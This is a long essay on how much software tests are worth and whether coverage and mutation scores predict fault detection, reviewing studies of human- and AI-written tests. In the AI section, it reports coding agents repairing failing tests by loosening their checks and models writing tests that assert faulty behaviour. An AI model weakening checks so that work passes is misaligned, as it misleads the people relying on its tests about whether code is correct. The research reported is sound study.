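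CrowdStrike learned the value of the missing test only because it didn't have it. If a tester had written the test in the spring, it would have failed, an engineer would have added the missing value, and the bug tracker would have recorded a small mistake that took an afternoon to fix. Nobody reading that record would have guessed that the test had prevented a loss of billions.

### Why prevented failures go uncounted

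To value a test, a company has to compare what happened with what would have happened without it. Meta can calculate how much computing a prevented slowdown would have wasted, because the slower code would have wasted a similar amount every day. A prevented failure is harder to value, because somebody has to estimate how often customers would have triggered the fault, how long it would have remained, and what each failure would have cost.

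The value of a test is especially uncertain when the test guards against a rare, large loss. Suppose a failure would cost $5 billion. If it would happen with a probability of 1 in 10,000 each year without the test, the test is worth an average of $500,000 a year. If the probability is 1 in 100,000, the test is worth $50,000 a year. The company can't tell from experience which probability is right, because in either case it would almost certainly go ten years without the failure even if a manager cut the test, and the manager's decision would then look right.

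In 2001, the management researchers Nelson Repenning and John Sterman described what this does to an organisation in the article *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, drawing on case studies of companies trying to improve how they worked. A company's output depends on how many hours people work and how capable its processes are. If people stop spending time on improvement and maintenance, output rises at once, but the processes slowly deteriorate. People then have to work harder to meet their targets, which leaves less time for improvement. Repenning and Sterman called this the "capability trap".

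Suppose the shop's programmer spends 5 of her 40 hours a week on tests. If she stops, she has 14% more time for new features, and her manager can see the difference within a week. The extra faults may take months to appear. She then spends her time on urgent repairs, and the manager may praise her for them. The case studies came largely from manufacturing and product development, so they show how testing could lose support, but not how often it does.

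Performance work has the same problem when it prevents something other than computer use. Gregg recalls analysing a plan to rewrite all of a company's code, which was expected to make it ten times faster. He found that the gain would be less than 10%, and the company dropped the project, which would have taken about a year. He considers this one of the biggest successes of his career, but it didn't reduce any bills, and he can describe the benefit only as engineering time saved.

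Failures that do reach users are also easy to undercount, because most people don't report them. To estimate how many don't, Luu had AI agents list major incidents at his company in which a site or feature failed for everyone who tried to use it, then search for each incident's support tickets. There were typically about 200 affected users per ticket, and often between 100 and 1,000. At the typical ratio, an incident with six tickets would have affected about 1,200 people, but Luu has heard colleagues describe such incidents as affecting "only six users".

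This is a rough figure from one company. Luu found that the agents had identified many more tickets than staff had already linked to incidents, but both the agents and staff may have missed some. He read only a handful of the tickets himself. He guesses that the ratio is well above 1,000 for many less serious problems and above 10,000 for many subtle ones, but he hasn't measured it.

Even with one complaint for every 200 wrong charges, the shop's 500 wrong charges would produce only two or three complaints a year. The true number might be lower, because a charge for shipping that should have been free is harder for a customer to notice than a page that doesn't load.

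### What incident records can recover

Companies can make some of this value visible by recording failures systematically. *Site Reliability Engineering*, a 2016 book by Google engineers, describes an *error budget*, which is how much a service may fail before its team must act. If the target is for 99.9% of requests to succeed, the budget is 0.1%, or 1,000 failures per million requests. A team that uses up its budget stops releasing new features until the service is reliable enough again. Failures then delay work that managers care about, even if no customer complains.

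The book also shows how to put a price on reliability. If a service earns 1 million dollars and its success rate rises from 99.9% to 99.99%, the improvement is worth 0.09% of 1 million, or 900 dollars. This assumes that each failed request loses the revenue of an average request. That may be reasonable for a page that doesn't load, but it would greatly understate the cost of a crash like CrowdStrike's.

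A company could put a dollar value on its tests, much as Meta does with regressions. Suppose the shop's tests stopped 20 faults last year, and similar faults that reached customers in the past cost an average of 400 dollars each in refunds and staff time. If the programmer thinks somebody would have caught half of the 20 before release anyway, the tests saved about 4,000 dollars. She can compare that with the cost of writing and running them. Her guess of one half is the least certain number, but she can try other values and see whether the tests would still save more than they cost.

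This requires records that many companies don't keep. NIST found in 2002 that most companies only counted the defects that appeared during testing, because they lacked quality metrics. CISQ suggests that engineers record the time they spend finding and fixing each bug, on a form that takes a minute a day. The company could then calculate the cost of its staff's time, though not its customers' losses.

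An error budget that counted only crashed or unanswered requests would also miss the fault at 50. The shop's computer answers every order promptly, so each wrong charge would count as a success. To count those charges as failures, the shop would need an oracle, meaning a way to determine the right charge, such as a monthly check of a few hundred orders against the shipping rule.

Records are least useful for the largest losses, because a single company may never suffer one. Insurers can estimate how often these losses happen by pooling the records of thousands of companies, but they still can't tell a company which of its tests will prevent such a loss.

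## Do coverage and mutation scores predict fault detection in human-written code?

Teams can use incident records to put a value on tests only after some failures have reached customers. Coverage and mutation scores are available as soon as the tests exist, so they would be useful if suites with higher scores also detected more faults. To check whether they do, researchers take a program with known faults, make many test suites for it, and compare each suite's score with the number of faults it detects.

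The number of tests complicates the comparison. A suite of 300 tests will usually run more code and detect more faults than a suite of 30. Coverage could therefore rise along with fault detection only because both increase with the number of tests. Many researchers address this with *size control*, comparing only suites with equal numbers of tests. Others argue that size control can itself give the wrong answer.

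### 31,000 suites for five Java programs

By 2014 a dozen experiments had compared coverage with fault detection, mostly on programs of fewer than 6,000 lines, and their results disagreed. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, used five Java programs of 80,000 to 724,000 lines, including a database and a charting library. They randomly drew 1,000 suites of each size (3, 10, 30, 100 tests and so on) from each program's own tests, then measured the coverage of all 31,000 suites and counted the mutants each one killed.

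They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of all pairs of suites in which the suite with more coverage also kills more mutants, minus the share in which it kills fewer. A tau of 0.8 means the coverage and mutation rankings agree on 90% of pairs, and a tau of zero means they agree on half, as they would by chance.

When the researchers ignored size, tau was between 0.79 and 0.95 for every program. When they controlled for size, tau fell by an amount that varied by program. For Apache POI, a library that handles Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, so coverage was still informative. For Joda Time, a library for dates and times, it fell from at least 0.80 to almost zero.

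Coverage and mutation scores are almost bound to agree to some extent, because a suite can't kill a mutant in code it never runs. Inozemtseva and Holmes therefore also calculated the share of mutants each suite killed in the code it ran. Suppose one suite covers 50% of the mutants and kills 80% of those, while another covers 60% and kills 70%. The second suite kills more mutants in total, 42% against 40%, but the first tests the code it runs more thoroughly. This share generally had a low correlation with coverage among suites of the same size.

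Stricter kinds of coverage predicted fault detection no better. Statement coverage, branch coverage and a form similar to the one American aviation rules require for the most critical software ranked the suites almost identically, with a tau above 0.9 between any two. Inozemtseva and Holmes suggest that the aviation requirement may therefore raise costs without raising quality. Their data are weak evidence for this claim, because the rule requires complete coverage and their random suites rarely came close to it. Several earlier experiments had found that fault detection improves mainly at very high coverage.

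The experiment also used mutants rather than real faults. Some mutants behave exactly like the original program, so no test can kill them. The researchers assumed this was true of every mutant that survived a program's full set of tests and excluded those mutants, which removed 35% of the mutants for Apache POI. Some of these probably survived because the developers' tests had gaps. The experiment could not detect those gaps because excluding the survivors gave the full set a perfect score.

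A study by Rahul Gopinath, Carlos Jensen and Alex Groce at the same conference seemed to contradict these results. It compared about 250 Java projects and found that statement coverage correlated strongly with the share of mutants killed, and that accounting for the number of tests did not improve the prediction. The two studies made different comparisons. Coverage may distinguish a well-tested project from a neglected one but be of little use for comparing two random samples of 100 tests from the same project, because those samples probably cover similar amounts of code.

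### Mutants against 357 real faults

Both studies relied on mutants, so their results matter only if suites that kill mutants also detect real faults. In *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (2014), Just, Jalali and colleagues tested this with faults that developers had made and later fixed. They searched the histories of five Java programs and found 1,179 changes that looked like fixes. They kept the 357 faults they could reproduce with a test and separate from unrelated changes.

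When developers fix a fault, they usually add or strengthen a test that exposes it. The study could therefore compare a suite that missed the fault with one that detected it, where the two differed by only one test. For 73% of the faults, that test also killed at least one mutant that the older tests had missed. This result measures the coupling effect, which logic alone could not establish.

However, the mutation score rose so little that a programmer watching it would hardly notice. When the new test ran no new statements, it killed only two more mutants on average. The experiment had 230,000 mutants, or about 640 for each fault, so detecting a fault raised the score by roughly 0.3 percentage points.

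For the other 95 faults, the new test killed no additional mutants. Just and colleagues judged that better mutation tools could imitate 32 of them, for example by swapping two arguments of a function. They saw no practical way to imitate the remaining 63, most of which came from a wrong algorithm. In one such fault, the program checked whether either of two whole numbers was zero by testing whether their product was zero. Some products were too large for the 32 bits the program used, so 65,536 times 65,536 came out as zero and the check wrongly reported that one of the numbers was zero.

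The researchers also had three tools generate 35,141 test suites. For 194 faults, some suites detected the fault and others did not. For 182 of those faults, the suites that detected the fault had significantly higher mutation scores, even when the researchers counted only mutants in code that both suites being compared ran. If you picked one suite of each kind at random, the one that detected the fault would have the higher score between 66% and 81% of the time, depending on the program.

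One of the tools, EvoSuite, writes tests to raise a chosen score. When the target was branch coverage, its suites averaged 21 tests, and 21.1% of the suites detected the fault. When the target was killing mutants, which is harder, the suites averaged about eight times as many tests (171), but the detection rate rose only slightly, to 24.1%. Unlike a programmer, the tools had the advantage of working from the corrected program, so their assertions recorded its correct behaviour.

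Just and colleagues controlled for coverage but not for the number of tests, which averaged 6,929 in the suites generated by one tool, Randoop. Some of the link between mutation scores and the detection of real faults could therefore have been due to suite size.

### Measuring the program that has the fault

Using the corrected program can also distort the scores. Suppose the shop gives members free shipping, but the programmer forgot to check for membership. Neither of her tests, at 80 and 20, is for a member, but together they take both branches of the faulty program, so branch coverage is 100%. The corrected program checks membership separately, so it has four branches, and the same two tests take only three of them. An experimenter who required full coverage of the corrected program would have to add a test for a member, and that test would expose the fault. Branch coverage would then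 appear to detect a fault that it would not help the programmer find, since she has only the faulty program.

In *An Empirical Study on Mutation, Statement and Branch Coverage Fault Revelation*, Titcheu Chekam, Papadakis and colleagues (2017) call this the "Clean Program Assumption". They found that it does not always hold, which casts doubt on most of the earlier experiments. They ran an experiment that avoids it, using real faults from four widely used C programs, including the search tool grep. Of the four criteria compared, strong mutation testing, which requires a test to produce different output on the original and mutated programs, revealed the most faults. Fault detection began to rise significantly only at fairly high scores.

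This result favours mutation scores over coverage, but it makes a moderate mutation score hard to interpret. If fault detection hardly changes over most of the scale, raising the score from 40% to 50% may help a team very little, while a similar rise near the top could help a lot.

### The correlation that almost vanished

Mike Papadakis, one of the researchers on the C programs, returned to the question of size with a different team in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* (Papadakis, Shin et al., 2018). They used 68 faults in the C programs and 231 of the 357 Java faults, leaving out the other 126 because they would have taken too long to run. For each fault, they combined the developers' tests with automatically generated ones into a large pool and drew 10,000 random suites of each size.

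Most correlations between mutation score and fault detection ranged from 0.35 to 0.75 when the test suites varied in size, but fell to about 0.05 to 0.20 when the researchers controlled for size. The pattern held in both languages and when they used only the developers' tests. They concluded that the strong correlations in earlier work were mostly an effect of suite size.

They also compared the 10% of suites with the highest mutation scores with random suites of the same size. The high-scoring suites were significantly more likely to detect the fault for 138 of the 231 Java faults and 59 of the 68 C faults. In those cases the average gain was 11 percentage points for Java and 46 for C. So although the correlation is close to zero, a programmer choosing among suites of equal size would do well to take one with a very high mutation score.

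Papadakis and colleagues attribute this to the kind of mutants that make up the score. For half of the faults, at least one mutant behaved almost exactly like the fault, meaning that nearly the same tests detected both. But only about 1% of mutants behaved even moderately like the fault under study. The score gives every mutant equal weight, so the few relevant ones have little influence on it. This agrees with the earlier finding by Just and colleagues of two additional mutants per fault.

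### How size control can hide a good score

*Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020) argues that the low correlations are misleading. A small example shows why researchers control for test set size and how doing so can go wrong.

Suppose the shop's programmer has a pool of 20 tests, only one of which uses an order of 50. An experimenter draws random suites from the pool, half with 2 tests and half with 10. The small suites detect the fault 10% of the time and the large ones 50%. The experimenter then gives each suite a worthless score, its number of lines, where all tests are equally long. Larger suites have more lines and detect the fault more often, so line count has a correlation of 0.44 with fault detection. Among suites of equal size, the correlation disappears.

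Now suppose that 10 of the 20 tests use an order of 50, and that the score is perfect, rising only when a suite includes at least one of those tests. Only 1 of the 184,756 possible 10-test suites misses the fault, so if the experimenter draws 10,000 suites, all of them will almost certainly detect it. The suites then don't differ in whether they detect the fault, and the experimenter will record a correlation of zero even though the score is perfect.

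Real experiments rarely reach this extreme, but the same effect limits the correlation whenever most suites detect the fault or most miss it. If a score follows a bell curve and a share p of the suites detect the fault, then:

highest possible correlation = h / √(p(1 − p))

Here h is the height of the standard bell curve at the point that separates the top share p from the rest. When half the suites detect the fault, the highest possible correlation is 0.80. It falls to 0.58 when 90% detect it and to about 0.27 when 99% do. In the data from Papadakis and colleagues, most faults had a detection rate below 10% or above 90% at 11 of the 20 suite sizes.

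Chen and colleagues recalculated the correlation between mutation score and fault detection for four of the Java faults. The table shows the results for suites that varied in size and for suites of a fixed size, with sizes given as a share of the pool.

| Fault | Share of the pool's tests that detect it | Sizes from 0 to 20% | Size fixed at 5% | Size fixed at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lang-51 | 0.01% (one test) | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
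| Closure-100 | 0.38% | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| Math-6 | 2.0% | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Chart-24 | 42% | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

For Chart-24, practically every suite in the fixed-size samples detected the fault, so the correlation was zero however good the score was. For Lang-51, which only one test detects, fixing suite size made the correlation stronger. If suite size fully explained the link between score and fault detection, fixing it should have weakened the correlation for every fault.

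They also object that nobody sets out to write a particular number of tests. Developers write tests for a new feature or a reported bug, and the number follows from that. The number also depends on style, since a developer can split one long test into ten short ones without checking anything more.

Four of the paper's eight authors had also worked on the 2014 study of real faults that Papadakis and colleagues criticised, so they were defending their own result. But they used their critics' data, and the arithmetic is easy to check. It shows that correlations of 0.05 to 0.20 understate what mutation scores can do, but it doesn't give the right figure. The limit doesn't account for the Joda Time results, because it applies when a suite either detects or misses a single fault, and Inozemtseva and Holmes compared coverage with the number of mutants killed.

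### Choosing tests one at a time

Chen and colleagues propose a comparison that is closer to how people use these scores. They start with an empty suite and go through the developers' tests in random order, adding each one only if it raises the chosen score. At each step they check whether the suite detects the fault, and compare it with suites of the same size built using another score or at random. They repeat this 100 times for each of the 231 Java faults.

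Choosing tests by either coverage or mutation score worked better than choosing them at random. Coverage was at least as good a guide as mutation score until the suite had covered everything it could. After that, coverage could no longer guide the choice of tests, but surviving mutants still led to useful ones. At every suite size, the best method was to use coverage first and then switch to mutation. This order also uses fewer resources.

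They also looked at what happens when a team drops tests to save time. Most suites that kept just enough tests to preserve the mutation score still detected the fault, while suites that preserved only coverage lost much of their ability to detect it.

These results agree with those from the other side of the dispute, where Papadakis and colleagues found gains among the highest-scoring suites. However, much of the evidence comes from the same five Java programs, and it includes only faults that developers eventually found. Faults that nobody has noticed may be harder to detect and less like mutants.

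### When more coverage goes with more bugs but ranks fuzzers differently

Suite size is less of a problem when comparing fuzzers, because researchers can give every tool the same running time. In *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking* (2022), Marcel Böhme, László Szekeres and Jonathan Metzman ran 10 fuzzers on 24 programs for 23 hours. They found a very strong correlation between the amount of code a fuzzer covered and the number of bugs it found. But the fuzzers' rankings by coverage and by bugs found did not agree strongly, and the fuzzer that covered the most code did not necessarily find the most bugs.

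Coverage can correlate strongly with the number of bugs found even when the fuzzer with higher coverage finds fewer bugs. Suppose that after an hour fuzzer A has covered 4,000 branches and found 1 bug, while fuzzer B has covered 3,800 and found 2. After a day, A has covered 10,000 branches and found 5 bugs, while B has covered 9,500 and found 7. The correlation is strong because coverage and bugs rise together for each fuzzer, but B has found more bugs at both times despite covering fewer branches.

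Bug counts are often small, so luck can affect that ranking too. Even so, a team that picks a fuzzer because its coverage is slightly higher may pick the one that finds fewer bugs. A large difference in coverage is more informative, since a fuzzer that never gets past a program's first input check will find few bugs in the rest of the code.

### Finding gaps, choosing suites and predicting what remains

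People use coverage and mutation scores for three purposes, and the best supported is finding code that needs more tests. This use doesn't depend on any correlation between scores and fault detection, because a suite cannot detect a fault in code it never runs. Inozemtseva and Holmes recommend coverage for this purpose, though they advise against setting a coverage target.

Just and colleagues examined 480 tests that developers wrote to expose real faults. Of these, 222 ran statements that the older tests had not run, and another 153 ran no new statements but killed a mutant that the older tests had not. The remaining 105, or 22%, changed neither score. In the other 78% of cases, at least one score had shown a gap that the new test filled, so the scores could have helped. But a programmer looking at the scores beforehand would also have seen many other unexecuted lines and surviving mutants,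 with no way of telling which mattered.

Moderate evidence supports using these scores to choose between two test suites for the same program. The suite with the higher mutation score is more likely to detect a given fault, and this advantage is most reliable at the top of the scale. The evidence for coverage is weaker, especially when both suites already cover most of the code. A difference of one or two points in either score means little, since adding a test that detects a real fault may change the mutation score by less than that.

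The experiments give almost no support for predicting how many faults remain. Each test was of whether a suite would detect a single known fault, so none of the experiments provides a formula for converting a mutation score of 85% into a number of remaining faults. That number also depends on how many mistakes the programmers made, so a careful team with a score of 70% may have fewer faults left than a careless team with 90%.

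Papadakis and colleagues found that the mutation score and the number of tests, alone or together, did not predict fault detection well, even for known faults. They also report that earlier studies found only weak correlations between coverage or mutation scores and later bug fixes. The shop's programmer would get a better estimate of how often her program will still fail by testing a random sample of real orders.

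## Do the same scores work when AI writes the code or the tests?

When a language model writes tests, it usually chooses the inputs and expected results by reading the code. The same model may also have written that code. Its tests can therefore repeat the code's mistakes, and neither coverage nor a mutation score would reveal this. Experiments on human-written tests can't show how much this matters, so researchers have begun to repeat those experiments with AI.

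### Ranking models by their scores

Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) ran the largest of these repeats in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* They used 318 Java methods (functions that belong to a class) from 17 open-source projects. Developers had fixed a real fault in each method, so each had a faulty and a correct version. Eleven models, including Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote 101,123 tests. The researchers ran two of the models both with and without step-by-step reasoning, which made 13 model settings.

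In the main analysis, the models saw the correct version of each method and wrote tests for it, which imitates regression testing. A suite detected the fault if at least one of its tests passed on the correct version and failed on the faulty one.

The researchers compared scores with fault detection at three levels. Across models, they calculated each setting's average score and the share of faults its suites detected, which gave 13 pairs of numbers. Within one model, they calculated the same two numbers for the model's suites on 100 randomly drawn methods, and repeated this 1,000 times. For the combined analysis, they made similar draws from all the models' suites together. The table shows the correlations with fault detection.

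| Level of analysis | Branch coverage | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|
| Across models | 0.861 | 0.863 |
| All models combined | 0.385 | 0.475 |
| Within one model | Mostly below 0.2 | Below 0.4 |

A model whose suites cover more branches on average therefore usually detects more faults. But for any one model, how coverage varies between methods is a poor predictor of which faults it will detect. One possible reason is that a more capable model both reaches more branches and writes better assertions. If so, coverage would be a good way to rank models, but telling a weak model to raise its coverage might not help it detect more faults.

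The weak correlations within a model don't show how a programmer should choose between two suites for the same method. Each model setting produced only one suite per method, so the draws differed mainly in which methods they included.

The strong correlations also rest on only 13 points. The 95% confidence interval for 0.861 would run from about 0.59 to 0.96 if the points were independent, but they are not fully independent because two models appear twice. Branch coverage gave the highest of the six coverage correlations that Zhao and colleagues calculated across models. The other five, which used other kinds of coverage or another way of averaging, were between 0.50 and 0.62. But when the researchers fixed the number of tests per suite, the correlation for branch coverage was still 0.68 with 3 tests and 0.86 with 5 or 10.

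Suite size mattered much less than in the 2014 and 2018 experiments, with a correlation of only about 0.03 between the number of tests and the mutation score. According to Zhao and colleagues, this is because a model wrote each suite for a single method, instead of researchers drawing tests from a whole project. A longer suite may just mean that the method had more cases to check.

### A test that asserts the mistake

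When the models saw the faulty version instead, coverage correlated only weakly with fault detection at all three levels. One example is `StringUtils.equals`, a method that should report whether two pieces of text contain the same characters. Java can store text in several kinds of object, including `String` and `StringBuilder`. The correct version compares the characters whatever the kind of object, but the faulty version uses `String`'s built-in comparison, which returns "false" if the other object is not also a `String`.

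A model given the correct version wrote a test asserting that "abc" in a `String` equals "abc" in a `StringBuilder`. When it was given the faulty version and the same instructions, it wrote a test with the same input but asserted that the two are not equal. That test triggers the fault and adds to coverage, but it passes because it expects the faulty result. This is the same mistake as in the shipping test that asserts a charge of 5 dollars on an order of 50.

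Zhao and colleagues did not calculate mutation scores for the faulty versions, because mutation testing starts with a suite that passes on the original program. A correct test at 50 fails on the shop programmer's faulty function, so she would have to remove it before measuring, but she could keep the bad test because it passes.

Tests like these can remain in a project for a long time. In the experiment on SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, Charoosaei and colleagues followed the tests that asserted faulty behaviour through later changes to each project. Between 83% and 91% of them still passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. The researchers also combined faults from many changes in one copy of a project. At the end of the project's history, 83% to 92% of the faults still had a test that asserted them, while the developers' own tests detected 14% to 30%. The detection rate was low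 partly because the researchers had chosen faults that the developers' tests missed. They also assumed that nobody reviewed the generated tests before accepting them.

### Triggering hard faults without detecting them

Hamidi and colleagues studied what happens when AI writes both the program and the tests. They had five models, mostly small and cheap ones such as GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, write 233,300 Python programs for tasks from four benchmarks. For each task, each model wrote ten programs from the original description and ten from a version that other researchers had deliberately made worse, for example by leaving something out.

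The researchers counted a program as faulty if its output differed from that of the benchmark's reference solution on at least one test, which gave 73,785 faulty programs. Many of the faults were obvious, and about one in six changed the output of more than 99% of the tests. The researchers removed the 43,272 easiest faults and kept the 30,513 that fewer than a quarter of the tests triggered. For each task, they then selected the fault that the fewest tests triggered. This left 6,066 faults for about 2,300 tasks, so they must have made the selection separately for each model.

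The models then wrote a pool of tests for each faulty program. For each fault and criterion, the researchers built 100 suites by picking tests at random and keeping each one that raised the suite's score on that criterion, until the suite scored as high as the whole pool. The table shows the results, averaged over 20 combinations of model and benchmark.

| Criterion used to choose tests | Faults triggered | Faults detected |
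|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | 32.9% | 1.4% |
| Branch coverage | 38.9% | 2.0% |
| Mutation score | 32.2% | 1.8% |

The tests failed to detect about 19 out of 20 of the faults they triggered. For example, of all the faults in GPT-5-mini's programs for one benchmark, test suites chosen by branch coverage triggered 81% but detected only 0.7%. The inputs could often expose the fault, but the assertions were missing, too weak or wrong.

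Each fault was the hardest from up to 20 attempts at a task, so these percentages don't mean that AI-written tests miss 98% of all AI mistakes. Some of the faults may also not have been mistakes. Suppose a task description says that orders "over 50 dollars" ship free, but the reference solution also ships an order of exactly 50 free. A program that charges shipping for that order follows the description, yet it would count as faulty. A model that wrote a test from the description would assert the charge and appear to have missed a fault. The researchers also assumed that the reference solutions were correct, and any mistake in one could make a correct program look faulty.

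According to the study's abstract, mutation testing marginally outperforms coverage at both triggering and detecting faults, but branch coverage has the highest average on both. Those averages give every combination of model and benchmark equal weight, although one benchmark supplied 65% of the faults. If each combination is weighted by its number of faults, branch coverage still triggers the most, at 44%, compared with 40% for mutation testing and 37% for statement coverage. But mutation testing then detects the most, at 1.6%, compared with 1.1% and 1.0% for the other two. The differences are too small and too dependent on the method of averaging to support a ranking. For the same number of tests, all three criteria did little better than choosing tests at random.

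### Writing assertions without seeing the code

If faulty code misleads the model, hiding the code should help. Hamidi and colleagues took the tests that triggered a fault, removed their assertions, and had a model write new ones from the task description alone. For suites chosen by mutation score, the average fault detection rate rose from 1.8% to about 8.5%. The highest rate was 28.6%, for GPT-5-mini's programs on one benchmark.

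For suites chosen by coverage, detection did not change. The researchers explain that new assertions don't change the inputs, so coverage stays the same. That explains why the same tests would be chosen again, but not why better assertions on those tests detected nothing more, so the improvement is uncertain as well as modest. It also depended on the reference solution to identify which inputs triggered a fault, and a programmer testing new code wouldn't have one.

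A separate experiment involving two of the same researchers found a larger benefit. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) used the same five models and three of the same benchmarks. Tests that a model wrote after producing faulty code detected 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests it wrote without that code. Asking the model to reason step by step did not remove this disadvantage.

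Both rates are far above the 1% to 2% in the other experiment, partly because the faults were easier to detect. Konstantinou and colleagues allowed faults that up to half of the benchmark's tests exposed. They also changed the test-writing tool so that it corrected only compilation errors and left the model's assertions alone. Hamidi and colleagues used the tool's default settings. If those settings also let the model rewrite tests that failed on the faulty program, the rewriting would have removed some of the tests that had found the fault.

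A model can follow a description closely when the description covers the behaviour being tested. *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026) gave five models written requirements for ten real Java faults, but no code. The models' assertions agreed more with the requirements than with the program's behaviour. However, the researchers had written each requirement from the developers' fix for the fault, so it covered exactly the behaviour that had been wrong. Ordinary requirements often leave such details out, as the shop's would if they didn't mention orders of exactly 50.

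### Suites that do not run

A test has to run before it can detect anything. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python*, Al-Ahmad, Harshvardhan and colleagues (2026) tried four prompts with ten model configurations on 100 Python classes, which produced 4,000 suites. Only 2,099 completed mutation testing. The others crashed, could not load the class they were meant to test, or took too long. Depending on the model and prompt, between 7 and 84 of the 100 classes had a working suite.

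Coverage was almost useless for comparing the suites that ran. Median line and branch coverage was 100% for every combination of model and prompt. Mutation scores still varied, and their correlation with line coverage was only 0.11. Suites with more tests tended to have slightly lower mutation scores (correlation −0.31).

Leaving out the suites that failed to run can make a poor result look excellent. With the researchers' own prompt, DeepSeek Reasoner's suites killed an average of 96.2% of mutants, the highest in the study, but they ran for only 7 classes. GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched on averaged 90.2% and its suites ran for 78 classes. Counting every suite that didn't run as zero lowers the averages to about 7% and 70%. Human-written tests killed 88.3% of mutants on the 82 classes where they ran, but no model's suites ran on that same set of classes, so these scores aren't directly comparable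 either.

The experiment itself caused some of the failures. Most of the failures by Claude models happened because the prompt miscapitalized a class name and the model copied it. A programmer would notice the error immediately, and a coding agent that ran the tests could probably correct it.

Getting tests to run doesn't make their assertions stronger, though. *Executable but Unfaithful* (2026) compared coding agents with models that wrote tests without an agent's tools. In one comparison, all of the tests from three agents ran, but they killed no more mutants than the models' tests did. When a test failed, an agent often repaired it by making its checks less strict. All three agents used a DeepSeek model, so agents built on other models may behave differently.

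### When the code is a good guide to the answer

The strong correlations in the Java study and the very low detection rates in the Python study come from different uses of tests. In regression testing, the existing code is correct, so a model can read the right answers from it. It then only has to choose inputs on which a later mistake would change the output. Coverage and mutation scores give some information about how well it chooses them, which is probably why they were useful for comparing models.

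If the code already contains a fault, it gives a wrong answer on the inputs that matter. Zhao and colleagues also found that coverage lost its value in this situation, so the two studies agree on this point.

The shop's programmer can therefore use a mutation score to judge AI-written tests for a function that has worked well for years, but she would learn little from that score about whether a function an agent wrote this morning is correct. Many real changes contain both old and new code, so a single score for the whole suite would mix the two cases. For the new code, she could write the expected charges herself, or have a model write them from the shop's rules before giving it the code.

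### Stronger models and independent testers

The models in most of these experiments were small or dated from 2025, and newer ones seem to write better tests. *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests* (2026) reviewed tests that Claude models had written for Quay, an open-source project. It found critical flaws, such as assertions that were too weak, in 10.3% of 233 tests by Opus 4.5 and earlier models, compared with 3.7% of 214 tests by Opus 4.6 and later models.

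In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 precise specifications for three small Python services, including a room-booking system. The model wrote each service and its tests five times, and all 15 programs were correct. The researchers then planted 46 faults in correct versions of the services, and the model's tests detected 85.1% of them on average.

A second copy of the same model, which had not seen the conversation in which the first copy wrote the code, detected 95.4% of the faults. It wrote some tests from the specification alone and added others after reading the program. Most of the faults were easy for both copies to detect, and their results differed on only 12 of the 46. One of the services gave each payment request a key, so that sending the request again would not charge the customer twice. The first copy had correctly tied the key to the customer,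 but it never tested this. When the researchers tied the key to a single login session instead, the first copy's tests still passed, while the second copy's tests sometimes failed.

Tests written by GPT-5.5, a different company's model, detected no more faults than the original model's own tests. This is only one pair of models, so it doesn't show that using different models never helps.

These detection rates apply to regression testing, because the model wrote its tests for a program that was already correct. The model made no mistakes in the final programs, so the experiment can't show whether a stronger model would copy its own mistakes into its tests.

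Independent tests also caused false rejections. Only 0.7% of the independent copy's tests were truly wrong, but one failing test is enough to block a release. If each test in a suite of 100 had a 0.7% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, about half of such suites would reject a correct program. In the experiment, the independent tests rejected 14 of the 15 correct programs. That number fell to 8 after the researchers fixed a fault in their software for running the tests.

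On larger projects, even strong models leave faults in their code. Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, collected 212 past changes to open-source projects that had introduced a fault. Developers typically fixed the fault about three months later. For example, a change to the testing tool Pytest worked with one common way of installing Python packages but not with another. Eleven models, including Claude Opus 5, attempted the original tasks without being told about the faults. On average, they completed 60.7% of the tasks, but only 14.8% without introducing the same fault. Opus 5 did best, at 24.5%.

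When the researchers described the fault, the average success rate rose to 91.2%, so the models could usually write the right code once they knew about the case. The experiment measured programs, not tests, but a model that overlooks a case when writing the code may well overlook it again when writing the tests.

All of these experiments count only known faults, so they may underestimate AI. *PROBE* (2026) had coding agents search whole projects for bugs, and the best configuration found 20.8% of the bugs that the projects' maintainers had fixed. But a panel of AI judges, which the researchers checked against a human grader, confirmed 84% of the agents' other findings as real bugs. A test that detected one of those bugs would get no credit in an experiment that used only the maintainers' list.

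## What companies learn from using these measures

Unlike researchers running an experiment, a company doesn't know in advance which faults its tests should detect. It can wait for customers to run into faults and then compare those with its coverage or mutation results, but the comparison is hard to interpret. Suppose the shop's programmer tests the shipping code heavily because it often breaks, and leaves the page with the shop's address untested because it never does. Most of the bugs she records will be in the code with the highest coverage, even if the tests prevented many more. To find out what the tests achieved, she would need a control group, such as similar code that nobody tested, and companies rarely have one.

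### Coverage and the bugs people report

In 2009, Audris Mockus and colleagues compared test coverage with defects found after release in two commercial products, Windows Vista and a call-centre reporting system from Avaya. Code with higher coverage had slightly fewer defects in the Avaya system but more in Vista.

Kochhar, Lo and colleagues (2017), in *Code coverage and postrelease defects*, made the same comparison for 100 open-source Java projects. They ran each project's tests, which covered 38% of the code on average, and counted the bugs people reported in that release. Across projects, the rank correlation between coverage and bugs was −0.06, which could easily be chance (p = 0.56). Across individual files it was −0.02, which was statistically significant with tens of thousands of files but too small to be useful.

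As in the laboratory experiments, rare bugs limit how strong the correlation could be. There were at most about 3 bugs per hundred files on average, so even a perfect predictor would have a correlation of only about 0.3, but the observed correlation is far lower. The records are also incomplete, because a bug counts only if somebody reports it, and counts against a file only if a developer mentions it when fixing the code. A badly tested project with few users can therefore appear to have few bugs.

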